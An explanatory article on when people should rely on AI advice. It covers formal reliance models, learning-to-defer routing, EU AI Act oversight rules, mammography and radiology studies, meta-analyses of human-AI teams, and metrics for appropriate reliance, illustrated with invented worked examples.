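# When a person decides whether to rely on an AI's advice: teaching, prediction, design and incentives

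## The setting: an AI advises and a person decides

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system (the advisor) gives advice on a case, and a person sees the advice and makes the final decision. The person can choose in each case whether to follow the advice. The pair's performance therefore depends on how good the advice is and whether the person follows it in the right cases.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 breast cancer screening sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023. The radiologists could read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in a viewer with an AI system from the company Vara. They first read the images with no alert on the screen. If a radiologist judged the images unsuspicious but the AI had scored them as highly suspicious,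 the viewer raised an alert and marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist then accepted or rejected the alert. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts were followed by 204 cancer diagnoses. Only two to three years of follow-up could show whether the rejections were right.

Accepting such an alert is a clear case of reliance, which means acting on the advice. Reliance is easiest to measure when the person would have answered differently without the advice. Observers can see it with the German viewer because the radiologist commits to an answer before the alert appears. When the advice is on the screen from the start, an observer can't easily tell whether a matching answer came from the advice or from the person.

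Psychologists studied this arrangement long before AI, with people in both roles. In a typical judge-advisor experiment, one participant (the judge) gives an estimate, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. How far the judge moves towards the advice shows how much weight the judge gave it. Researchers commonly found that judges stayed too close to their first estimate.

### The formal model

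Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, wrote the setting down as a small formal model. Each case has a right answer Y. The AI receives an input X, and the person has their own view of the case, Z, which may include things that X lacks. Four parts then produce a decision:

- The AI's predictor, π_Y, turns X into an answer.
- The AI's message, A, is what the person gets to see: usually the answer, perhaps with an explanation.
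- The person's own predictor, h(Z, A), is the answer the person would give without handing the case over.
- The rejector, r(Z, A), is the person's choice between the two answers. It equals 1 if the person uses the AI's answer and 0 if not.

(The name "rejector" is a little confusing, since r = 1 means that the person accepts the AI's answer.) The final decision M is

$$M(Z,A)=\begin{cases}\pi_Y(X) & \text{if } r(Z,A)=1\\ h(Z,A) & \text{if } r(Z,A)=0\end{cases}$$

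and the expected loss of the pair is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\pi_Y(X),Y)\cdot\mathbb{1}\{r(Z,A)=1\}\;+\;\ell(h(Z,A),Y)\cdot\mathbb{1}\{r(Z,A)=0\}\,\big]$$

ℓ is the loss from a wrong answer, and the indicators 𝟙 ensure that only the loss of whichever party decided the case is counted. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L is the pair's error rate and 1 − L is its combined accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when the person decides with the advice. For a given AI and h, the best rejector uses the AI's answer wherever the person's expected loss is at least as large as the AI's.

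The rejector, r, is the person's reliance policy, the rule (explicit or not) by which they decide when to follow the advice. Mozannar and colleagues also treat it as the person's mental model of the AI. People who know that one AI makes far more errors than another react differently to the same message from each, so r can't depend only on Z and A. The person has to form r from a description of the AI or from experience with it, and r goes out of date when the AI changes. Mozannar and colleagues assume the person is already an expert at the task, so they hold h fixed and try to improve only r, by taking the person through selected examples before use.

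People can do more than choose between two answers. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper, lists three options: ignore the AI, use its answer as it stands, or work out an answer together with it. The paper covers only the first two. In its model, a person who ignores the AI answers as if there had been no advice, whereas in the 2021 model the person's own answer, h(Z, A), can still depend on the message.

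### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no cases of two types, 500 of each. On type A the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 75%. On type B the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 80%. Four simple reliance policies give these results:

| Reliance policy | Right on type A (of 500) | Right on type B (of 500) | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignore the AI | 375 | 400 | 77.5% |
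| Always follow the AI | 475 | 300 | 77.5% |
| Follow it on type A only | 475 | 400 | 87.5% |
| Follow it on type B only | 375 | 300 | 67.5% |

The person and the AI are equally accurate overall, so their average accuracy is no guide to whom to trust. All of the gain comes from knowing the types. Under the third policy, the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, which is called complementarity. Under the fourth, the same pair does worse than either alone.

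Real systems show a similar pattern, though their numbers are less tidy. In the 2023 traffic-light study, people decided whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each image appeared next to a detector's answer and a "Use AI" button. The detector was right 78% of the time, and people working alone were right 72% of the time. But the detector's accuracy was 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and only 62% on images with one to four. The detector is a 2015 design, so its error rates are out of date.

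An AI can perform differently on different groups of people. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain. Among women attending for the first time, the AI would have recalled 7.1% for further tests, against 11.8% for the first human reader, and it detected at least about as many cancers. Among women with earlier screens, it detected the most cancers but also recalled the most women. Whether to follow the AI's advice on a recall may well depend on whether the woman has been screened before.

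### Letting a model do the routing

Routing means choosing, for each case, whether the AI's answer or the person's becomes the decision. The person doesn't have to make this choice. In learning to defer, a trained model decides which cases go to the AI and which to the person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018, who presented it as a way to make joint decisions more accurate and fairer, and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who treated learning the predictor and the rejector (the part that decides when to defer) as a single problem. Later versions handle several experts. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), a deferral function assigns each case to the most suitable expert, taking into account each expert's cost.

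The loss in learning to defer is close to the one above, but there the rejector r is software, which a developer can train directly on data. When r is in a person's head, the developer can only try to teach it. In the invented example, a software router that can tell type A from type B scores 87.5% on its first day, and nobody has to learn anything. Leaving the routing to the person therefore requires good reasons.

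### Reasons for leaving it to the person

One reason a person decides is law and accountability. Mozannar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that legal constraints may bar a machine from making final decisions when the stakes are high. For example, Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme requires people to do both readings of a mammogram, as Kelly and colleagues note, so replacing one reader with an AI would require changing the national guidelines.

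The EU's AI Act has a broader but weaker rule. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply such a system in a form that lets the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The rule doesn't require a person to make every decision, so on a plain reading, a system that routes cases by itself could comply if an overseer can step in. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it (with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control).

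These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU legislation listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and education among the Annex III uses, and medical devices among the Annex I products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

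Article 14 of the AI Act gives the overseer the power to ignore the advice, but less guidance on when to use it. The overseer should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

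Another reason is that conditions change after training. A router learns from past data on both the AI and the person, and either can change. A sudden rise in the number of patients may make a doctor less accurate than the router assumes. A person who makes the final decision can notice the change and adapt. The change can be large. In the British mammography study, Kelly and colleagues set the AI's recall threshold with data from 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023 without affecting patients. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with the 3.8% and 5.3% recalled by the first human readers. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. This is good evidence that conditions change, but weaker evidence that an individual reader would notice, because the team found the problem by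 monitoring recall rates across thousands of cases, and the rates varied a lot from week to week.

The person may also have information that the AI lacks. A doctor has talked to the patient, and the AI may have only the image. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) isolates the problem in a synthetic task with four possible answers and two yes/no features, where the model gets one feature and the expert gets the other. Neither can recover the answer alone. A router that picks one of them throws away what the other had. A person who reads the AI's message can in principle use both, which is what the A in h(Z, A) allows for. (Whether people combine the two well is a separate matter.)

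Mozannar and colleagues also argued on practical grounds that one AI can serve every expert, and that a new colleague needs only some training in how to use it. This argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2021. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, agree that standard learning to defer needs training data labelled by every expert, plus burdensome retraining when the team changes. Their alternative, which avoids most of this work, computes a set of plausible answers for each case and sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. On two image datasets, this cut the labels needed per expert by up to 91.3%.

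### "They can always ignore it"

AI advice sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, even when the person is free to ignore it. Mozannar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, in theory, advice should never hurt, because a person can ignore bad advice and do exactly as well as before. They added that studies of human-AI teams often found the opposite. Those studies are now several years old, and the German screening results point the other way. Radiologists detected an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls. However, they chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so this wasn't a randomised trial, and Vara employees were among the authors.

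The argument proves only that a person can do at least as well with the AI's advice as without it. In the invented example, "always ignore the AI" is one of the available policies and scores 77.5%, so the best available policy scores at least that much. To conclude that the person will do at least as well with the advice, we must also assume that they pick a policy at least as good as always ignoring it, and that takes some knowledge of when to ignore it.

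How much knowledge? Say the person follows the AI on a share a of the type A cases and a share b of the type B cases, and that within each type the choice has nothing to do with whether the AI happens to be right. Following it on all of type A gains 100 right answers (475 instead of 375), and following it on all of type B loses 100 (300 instead of 400). The expected number of right answers is then

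$$775 + 100a - 100b$$

The advice helps if a is larger than b and hurts if b is larger than a. Someone who follows it on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases gets 80.5% of decisions right. Someone who does the reverse gets 74.5% right, which is worse than having no AI. Both follow the AI in 75% of cases, so the difference comes from which advice they follow, and telling people to trust the AI more or less doesn't address that. The second person shows over-reliance on type B (following advice that is wrong) and under-reliance on type A (rejecting advice that is right).

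A sensible person might reach the full 87.5% accuracy without any teaching. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that untrained people might hand a case to the AI when their own chance of error exceeds some threshold, such as the AI's overall error rate, which is 22.5% in the example. The person errs on 25% of type A cases and 20% of type B, so this rule has them hand over type A and keep type B, which achieves the 87.5%. But the rule works only if they know they're five percentage points worse on type A than on type B, which is hard to notice without feedback.

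The guarantee also holds only if people can ignore advice they have already seen. If a wrong suggestion pulls a person's own answer towards it, "always ignore the AI" no longer gives 77.5%, because the person's own accuracy has dropped. The German viewer guards against this by withholding its alert until the radiologist has read the images, which Eisemann and colleagues say limits automation bias. It also tags examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone has read them, and Eisemann and colleagues think that automation bias may help to keep recalls down in that case. The argument so far covers only a single decision. Over a long relationship it needs further assumptions, since earlier advice can change how the person judges later advice.

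## Working out how much good use of the advice could gain

The invented example gave the accuracy of the AI and the person on each type of case. In a real setting, somebody has to measure them. It makes sense to do that before spending money on teaching people to use the advice, because sometimes there is nothing to gain.

### Ideal routing and the better party alone

A developer first collects the person's unaided answers and the AI's answers to the same cases. In one part of the radiology experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists read every case both with and without the AI. The two readings were at least two weeks apart so that memory of one wouldn't affect the other. The developer also needs the right answers and a number for how bad each kind of mistake is.

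The next step is to sort the cases into kinds, using only information that the person or the system has before the decision, such as the patient's age or the AI's stated confidence. For each kind k, let w_k be its share of all cases, and let H_k and A_k be the expected losses of the person and the AI. If one party decides everything, the lowest expected loss is

$$L_{\text{alone}}=\min\Big(\sum_k w_k H_k,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

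Ideal routing gives each kind of case to whichever party does better on it:

$$L_{\text{ideal}}=\sum_k w_k \min(H_k, A_k)$$

L_alone − L_ideal is the most that routing by kind could gain over the better party alone. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one party does at least as well as the other on every kind. In the invented example, the error rate is 22.5% for either party alone and 12.5% under ideal routing, so routing could gain at most ten percentage points.

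Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the same comparison with payoffs instead of losses, then measure the actual gain as a share of the available gain. The person who followed the AI on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases scored 80.5%, three points better than either party alone and 30% of the available gain. Guo and colleagues applied this measure to an older experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. In every condition, people working with the AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but had achieved only a small part of the available gain.

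An advisor's accuracy is a poor guide to this gain. Suppose a second AI is right on 82% of both types. It is more accurate than the first AI (77.5%), and the person should always follow it, which gives 82%, but the first AI gives 87.5% when the person uses it well. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, make the general point that a weaker model can be the better advisor for a particular expert if it is strong where that expert is weak. They also point out that advice can improve a decision only where it contradicts the person, and that experts spend a lot of time on contradictions. A developer should subtract the value of that time from the gain.

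### Why hindsight overstates the gain

Counting how often at least one party was right, without sorting the cases first, gives an accuracy that nobody could reach. Suppose the person and the AI each answer yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each is right half the time, and at least one of them is right 75% of the time. The count therefore shows a possible gain of 25 percentage points, even though no way of choosing between their answers does better than 50%.

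The same thing happens with competent parties. In the invented example, if the person's and the AI's errors are independent within each type, at least one of them is right on 95.4% of cases. Knowing each case's type would let the pair be right on 87.5%. To gain the other 7.9 points, they would have to know which of them happened to be right on each case.

Guo and colleagues treat the hindsight figure as an upper bound and also compute a lower bound. To get the lower bound, an algorithm groups similar cases into clusters, picks the better party for each cluster using one part of the data, and scores those choices on the rest. More clusters can catch finer differences between the parties, but they also make the choices fit the first part of the data better than the rest, so the number of clusters is a compromise. The true value of ideal routing should lie between the two bounds, allowing for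 sampling error.

Sampling error can be large. With 50 cases of a given kind, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about six points. Fifty cases are enough to detect that the AI is 20 points worse on type B, but far too few to establish a difference of five points.

### Why stated confidence isn't enough

All of this takes data on both the person and the AI. It would take less work to have each state a confidence and settle disagreements by a fixed rule, such as going with whoever is more confident, but no such rule is safe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, even for cases where both parties are perfectly calibrated (for example, when either gives a 90% chance of yes, the answer turns out to be yes 90% of the time).

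Their setting has two or more forecasters, each of whom gives a probability that the answer is yes. A combination rule is a fixed function C that turns the probabilities into a yes or a no:

$$C:[0,1]^n\to\{0,1\}$$

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate forecaster in every possible setting with calibrated forecasters. They prove that any rule meeting even this very weak requirement always follows the same forecaster, except for ties at exactly 50% and cases where another forecaster is completely certain.

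An invented set of 200 cases shows what goes wrong:

| AI's chance of yes | Person's chance of yes | Cases | Of which yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Suppose an AI and a person are both calibrated. Each says 90% in 100 cases, of which 90 are "yes", and 40% in another 100, of which 40 are "yes", so each is right 75% of the time alone. But when they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong, so a rule that follows the more confident party scores 70%. Averaging their probabilities also scores 70%, because it gives 65%, and therefore "yes", on every disagreement. Somebody with records of both parties' past answers would see that the correct answer is always "no" when they disagree, and would score 80%.

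The proof generalises this. If a rule sometimes goes against a forecaster, one can construct a setting in which that forecaster is right in exactly those cases, and add other cases that keep everyone calibrated. Combining such settings, one for each forecaster, produces a setting in which the rule does worse than all of them. High confidence doesn't prevent this, because a forecast of 95% may be far from 95% accurate among the cases where the other party disagrees. Complete certainty is the only exception, so the one safe form of collaboration is for one party to decide and the other to override it only when certain.

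The theorem covers deterministic rules that answer yes/no questions using only the probabilities, with accuracy as the goal. It concerns guarantees, so averaging may still work well in a particular hospital, but calibration alone is no reason to expect that. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit. One is independent errors, which nobody can count on when the person and the AI look at the same X-ray. The other is data on how the person's answers, the AI's answers and the right answers vary together, which the procedure above collects.

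### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

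People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so there was typically no complementarity. The true loss is probably a little smaller, because the better party was chosen by its score in the experiment, and some of those higher scores were due to luck.

When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). The type of task also mattered. Results were negative for choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and positive for creating content (0.19), though the positive result could be due to chance. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

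One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On bird images, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. Another explanation is that there is sometimes little to gain from better judgement. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a different experiment on fake hotel reviews, ideal routing was only marginally better than the AI alone.

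These experiments are now old, and few of them involved generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They again found that people and AI together did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on just 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but these comparisons are exploratory. The figures should also be treated with caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis covered only peer-reviewed work, so the models are older than the ones people use today.

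### The radiology experiment

Unlike most researchers, Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide which cases. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They treated the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

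The AI, an academic model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC (the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it) was 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own assessments reached 0.88, so combining them well could improve on the AI alone.

On average, the radiologists achieved none of this possible gain. They moved towards the AI's predictions, and their assessments improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but got worse when it was uncertain. The two effects cancelled out. In the statistical model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did make them more accurate.

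Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. The best assignment rarely paired a radiologist with the AI. For airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), even when missed diagnoses were treated as very harmful, only 51% of cases went to a radiologist, mostly without the AI. Compared with unassisted radiologists, the most accurate assignment made fewer serious errors and saved about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI. The available gain therefore depends on how well people can learn to use the advice, and these radiologists had only written instructions, a video and 50 example cases.

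### Doctors and the public using language models

Trials with language models have mostly found the same gap. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a later trial, on decisions about managing patients, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors by 6.5 points, though each case took about two minutes longer. The doctors with GPT-4 still didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes.

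GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer trials haven't overturned this. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but again they weren't shown to do better than the AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's help raised 46 doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time, so doctors missed over a third of the available corrections. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) also found that doctors with an AI were more accurate than doctors with only the internet. That comparison is useful to a hospital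 that will employ the doctors anyway, but it can't establish complementarity.

Written cases probably overstate how well the AI performs, since everything relevant is already in the text. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the information. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models from 2024 or, in the control group, any source they liked, to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. To work out the available gain, a developer should measure the AI on the questions people really type rather than use the 94.9% figure,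 because these users never gave the models such complete input.

### When the AI is better on every kind of case

If the AI has the lower expected loss on every kind of case, ideal routing always follows it, and departing from its advice lowers expected accuracy. Suppose the AI in the invented example improves to 85% on type B, so that it is more accurate than the person on both types and right 90% of the time overall. A person who follows it on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases is then right 88% of the time, compared with 77.5% alone. They do better with the AI's advice than without it, but two percentage points worse than the AI alone. The meta-analyses found the same pattern on average.

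Leaving the choice to the person then needs a justification other than accuracy on past cases. A legal requirement would be enough. Changing conditions are a weaker justification, because somebody can monitor for changes without deciding every case, as the British mammography team did. Information that only the person has is a better reason, but it should appear in the data. If the developer sorts cases using the AI's inputs alone, the AI can be more accurate on every kind of case even though the person would do better on some recognisable cases, such as those of patients with a telling clinical history.

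Neither meta-analysis breaks its results down finely enough to show how often the AI is better on every kind of case. *AutoAnalysis* found that generative AI alone was significantly better than people alone on decision tasks and about as good on creative ones, so studies of decisions now normally find that the AI is better on average. But an AI can be better on average without being better on every kind of case. The radiology AI beat most radiologists overall, yet unassisted radiologists did better than it on the cases where it was uncertain. The fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes close to the extreme case. For most systems, nobody has published a comparison by kind of case, and an old comparison may not hold for a new model, so a developer has to run it again when the AI changes.

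## Measuring whether a person relies on the advice at the right times

Comparing combined accuracy with ideal routing shows how much of the available gain the person and AI miss, but not why they miss it. The person may follow the AI too often, too rarely, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. These problems need different remedies, and the simplest measures of reliance don't distinguish between them.

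### From agreement to correct switching

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect, since it needs only the advice and the final decisions:

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac{\text{final decisions that match the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

Its weakness is that it counts every match as reliance, even if the person would have given the same answer without the advice. In the 1,000-case example, if the person's and the AI's errors are independent within each type, a person who never looks at the advice still agrees with it on 64% of cases.

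The switching rate, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), counts only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice:

$$\text{switching rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases where the first answer differed from the advice}}$$

The rate at which people switch to the AI's answer doesn't account for whether that answer was right. Someone who switches only to wrong answers can have the same rate as someone who switches only to right ones.

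With numerical estimates, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

If a person first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't show direction, since moving away from the advice, from 40 to 35, gives 0.25 too. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

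To bring in the quality of the advice, a researcher needs the right answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out case by case. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate of correct switching when the advice is right:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

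Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate of correct refusal when the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Here are all the measures for yes/no answers, applied to five ways of using the advice in the 1,000-case example:

| Behaviour | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
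| Never follow the AI | 64% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Toss a coin at each disagreement | 82% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Follow it on 90% of type A and 60% of type B | 90% | 72% | 80% | 37% | 80.5% |
| Follow it on type A only | 78% | 38% | 66% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Always follow it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 77.5% |

Agreement and switching rates don't show which policy is best. RAIR and RSR are more useful, but only together. For someone who switches at random, the two add up to 100%, however often they switch. A sum above 100% therefore means that the person is more likely to switch when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

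According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the two rates together produce complementarity. This standard is easy to meet, since the person in the third row meets it while getting only 30% of the available gain.

Reporting only RAIR can make an explanation look successful even when it lowers RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case (by 0.3% to 32.9%, 99% CI), but lowered RSR compared with no explanation (by 1.0% to 24.6%, 95% CI).

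Merging the two rates into one score causes a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, following advice slightly more often, whether it is right or wrong, raises the overall score.

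### The wrong amount or the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose the cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two answers differ:

$$\gamma=\Pr\big[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\big]$$

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's answer and y^H is the person's own answer before seeing it. Their method then compares four expected scores:

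- R_∅ is the score of the better party alone.
- R is the score under ideal routing.
- B is the score that people actually achieve with the advice.
- R^m is the best possible score for someone with the same reliance level as those people. To compute it, one ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI is expected to do than the person, and follows the AI from the top of the list until the reliance level is used up.

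The available gain is Δ = R − R_∅, and the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

With independent errors, the person and the AI in the 1,000-case example disagree as follows:

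| | AI right | Person right | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 118.75 | 18.75 | 137.5 |
| Type B | 60 | 160 | 220 |

They give the same answer in the other 642.5 cases, and that answer is right in 596.25 of them. A person who tosses a coin at each disagreement is right in half of the 357.5 disagreements, for a total of 775 right answers, or 77.5%.

R^m is the score the person would get by keeping the reliance level at 50% but choosing well when to follow the AI. They can follow it in 178.75 disagreements, and the best choice is all 137.5 of type A and 41.25 of type B. They then get 118.75 right on type A and 141.25 on type B (11.25 by following the AI and 130 by refusing). Adding the 596.25 gives 856.25, or 85.6%. Under ideal routing, the person follows the AI only in the 137.5 type A disagreements, which lowers the reliance level to 38.5% and raises the score to 87.5%.

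The coin-tosser therefore over-relies, but over-reliance accounts for only 1.9 percentage points of the loss. Poor discrimination accounts for the other 8.1 points. These losses are 0.19 and 0.81 of the available ten-point gain, and they add up to 1 because the coin-tosser gets none of it.

The person who follows the AI on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases has the opposite problem. Their reliance level is 71.5%, and the best possible score at that level is 82.1%. They score 80.5%, so they lose 5.4 points by relying on the AI too often and only 1.6 by discriminating poorly between cases. If they cut back equally on both types until their reliance level was ideal, their score would fall to 79.1%, because they would give up good advice along with the bad. They need to cut back on type B instead. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a remedy for one loss will probably affect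 the other.

The split can change how researchers interpret an experiment. In the law school test experiment, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The original researchers suspected that explanations brought no overall improvement because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so better explanations would have to help people recognise those questions.

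The result also depends on how R is estimated. An estimate that picks the ideal party for each case in hindsight makes the coin-tosser seem to rely on the AI exactly the right amount, since the AI is right in exactly half of the disagreements. It also counts the whole gap, now 17.9 points, as discrimination loss, including the 7.9 points that could be gained only with hindsight. Guo and colleagues used the hindsight estimate in their main analyses, then confirmed their conclusions with the lower bound.

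Their framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit a person who settles on a number between their own estimate and the AI's. It also doesn't show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or oneself.

### When the person answers first

Every measure above except the agreement rate needs the person's own answer. Most researchers ask for it just before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this design and four showed the advice together with the question, with some papers using both.

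Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can change how they rely on it. In one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation alongside the question, and the other answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, answering first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. A switching rate from an experiment where people answer first may therefore be a poor guide to a product that shows its advice immediately. It is a better guide to a system like the German mammography viewer, which also waits for the radiologist's own reading.

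A researcher can instead collect the unaided answers in a separate session, as in the radiology experiment, so that people haven't just committed to an answer when they see the advice. But people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and some of those changes will look like switches caused by the advice.

### Disagreement about what is appropriate

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in their 22 experiments. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which looks only at whether the advice and the final decision were right. Another ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The three views can put the same case under very different labels:

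| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not classified | Beneficial reliance |

The first row is the reason for having an advisor at all, yet the dominance view files it under over-reliance.

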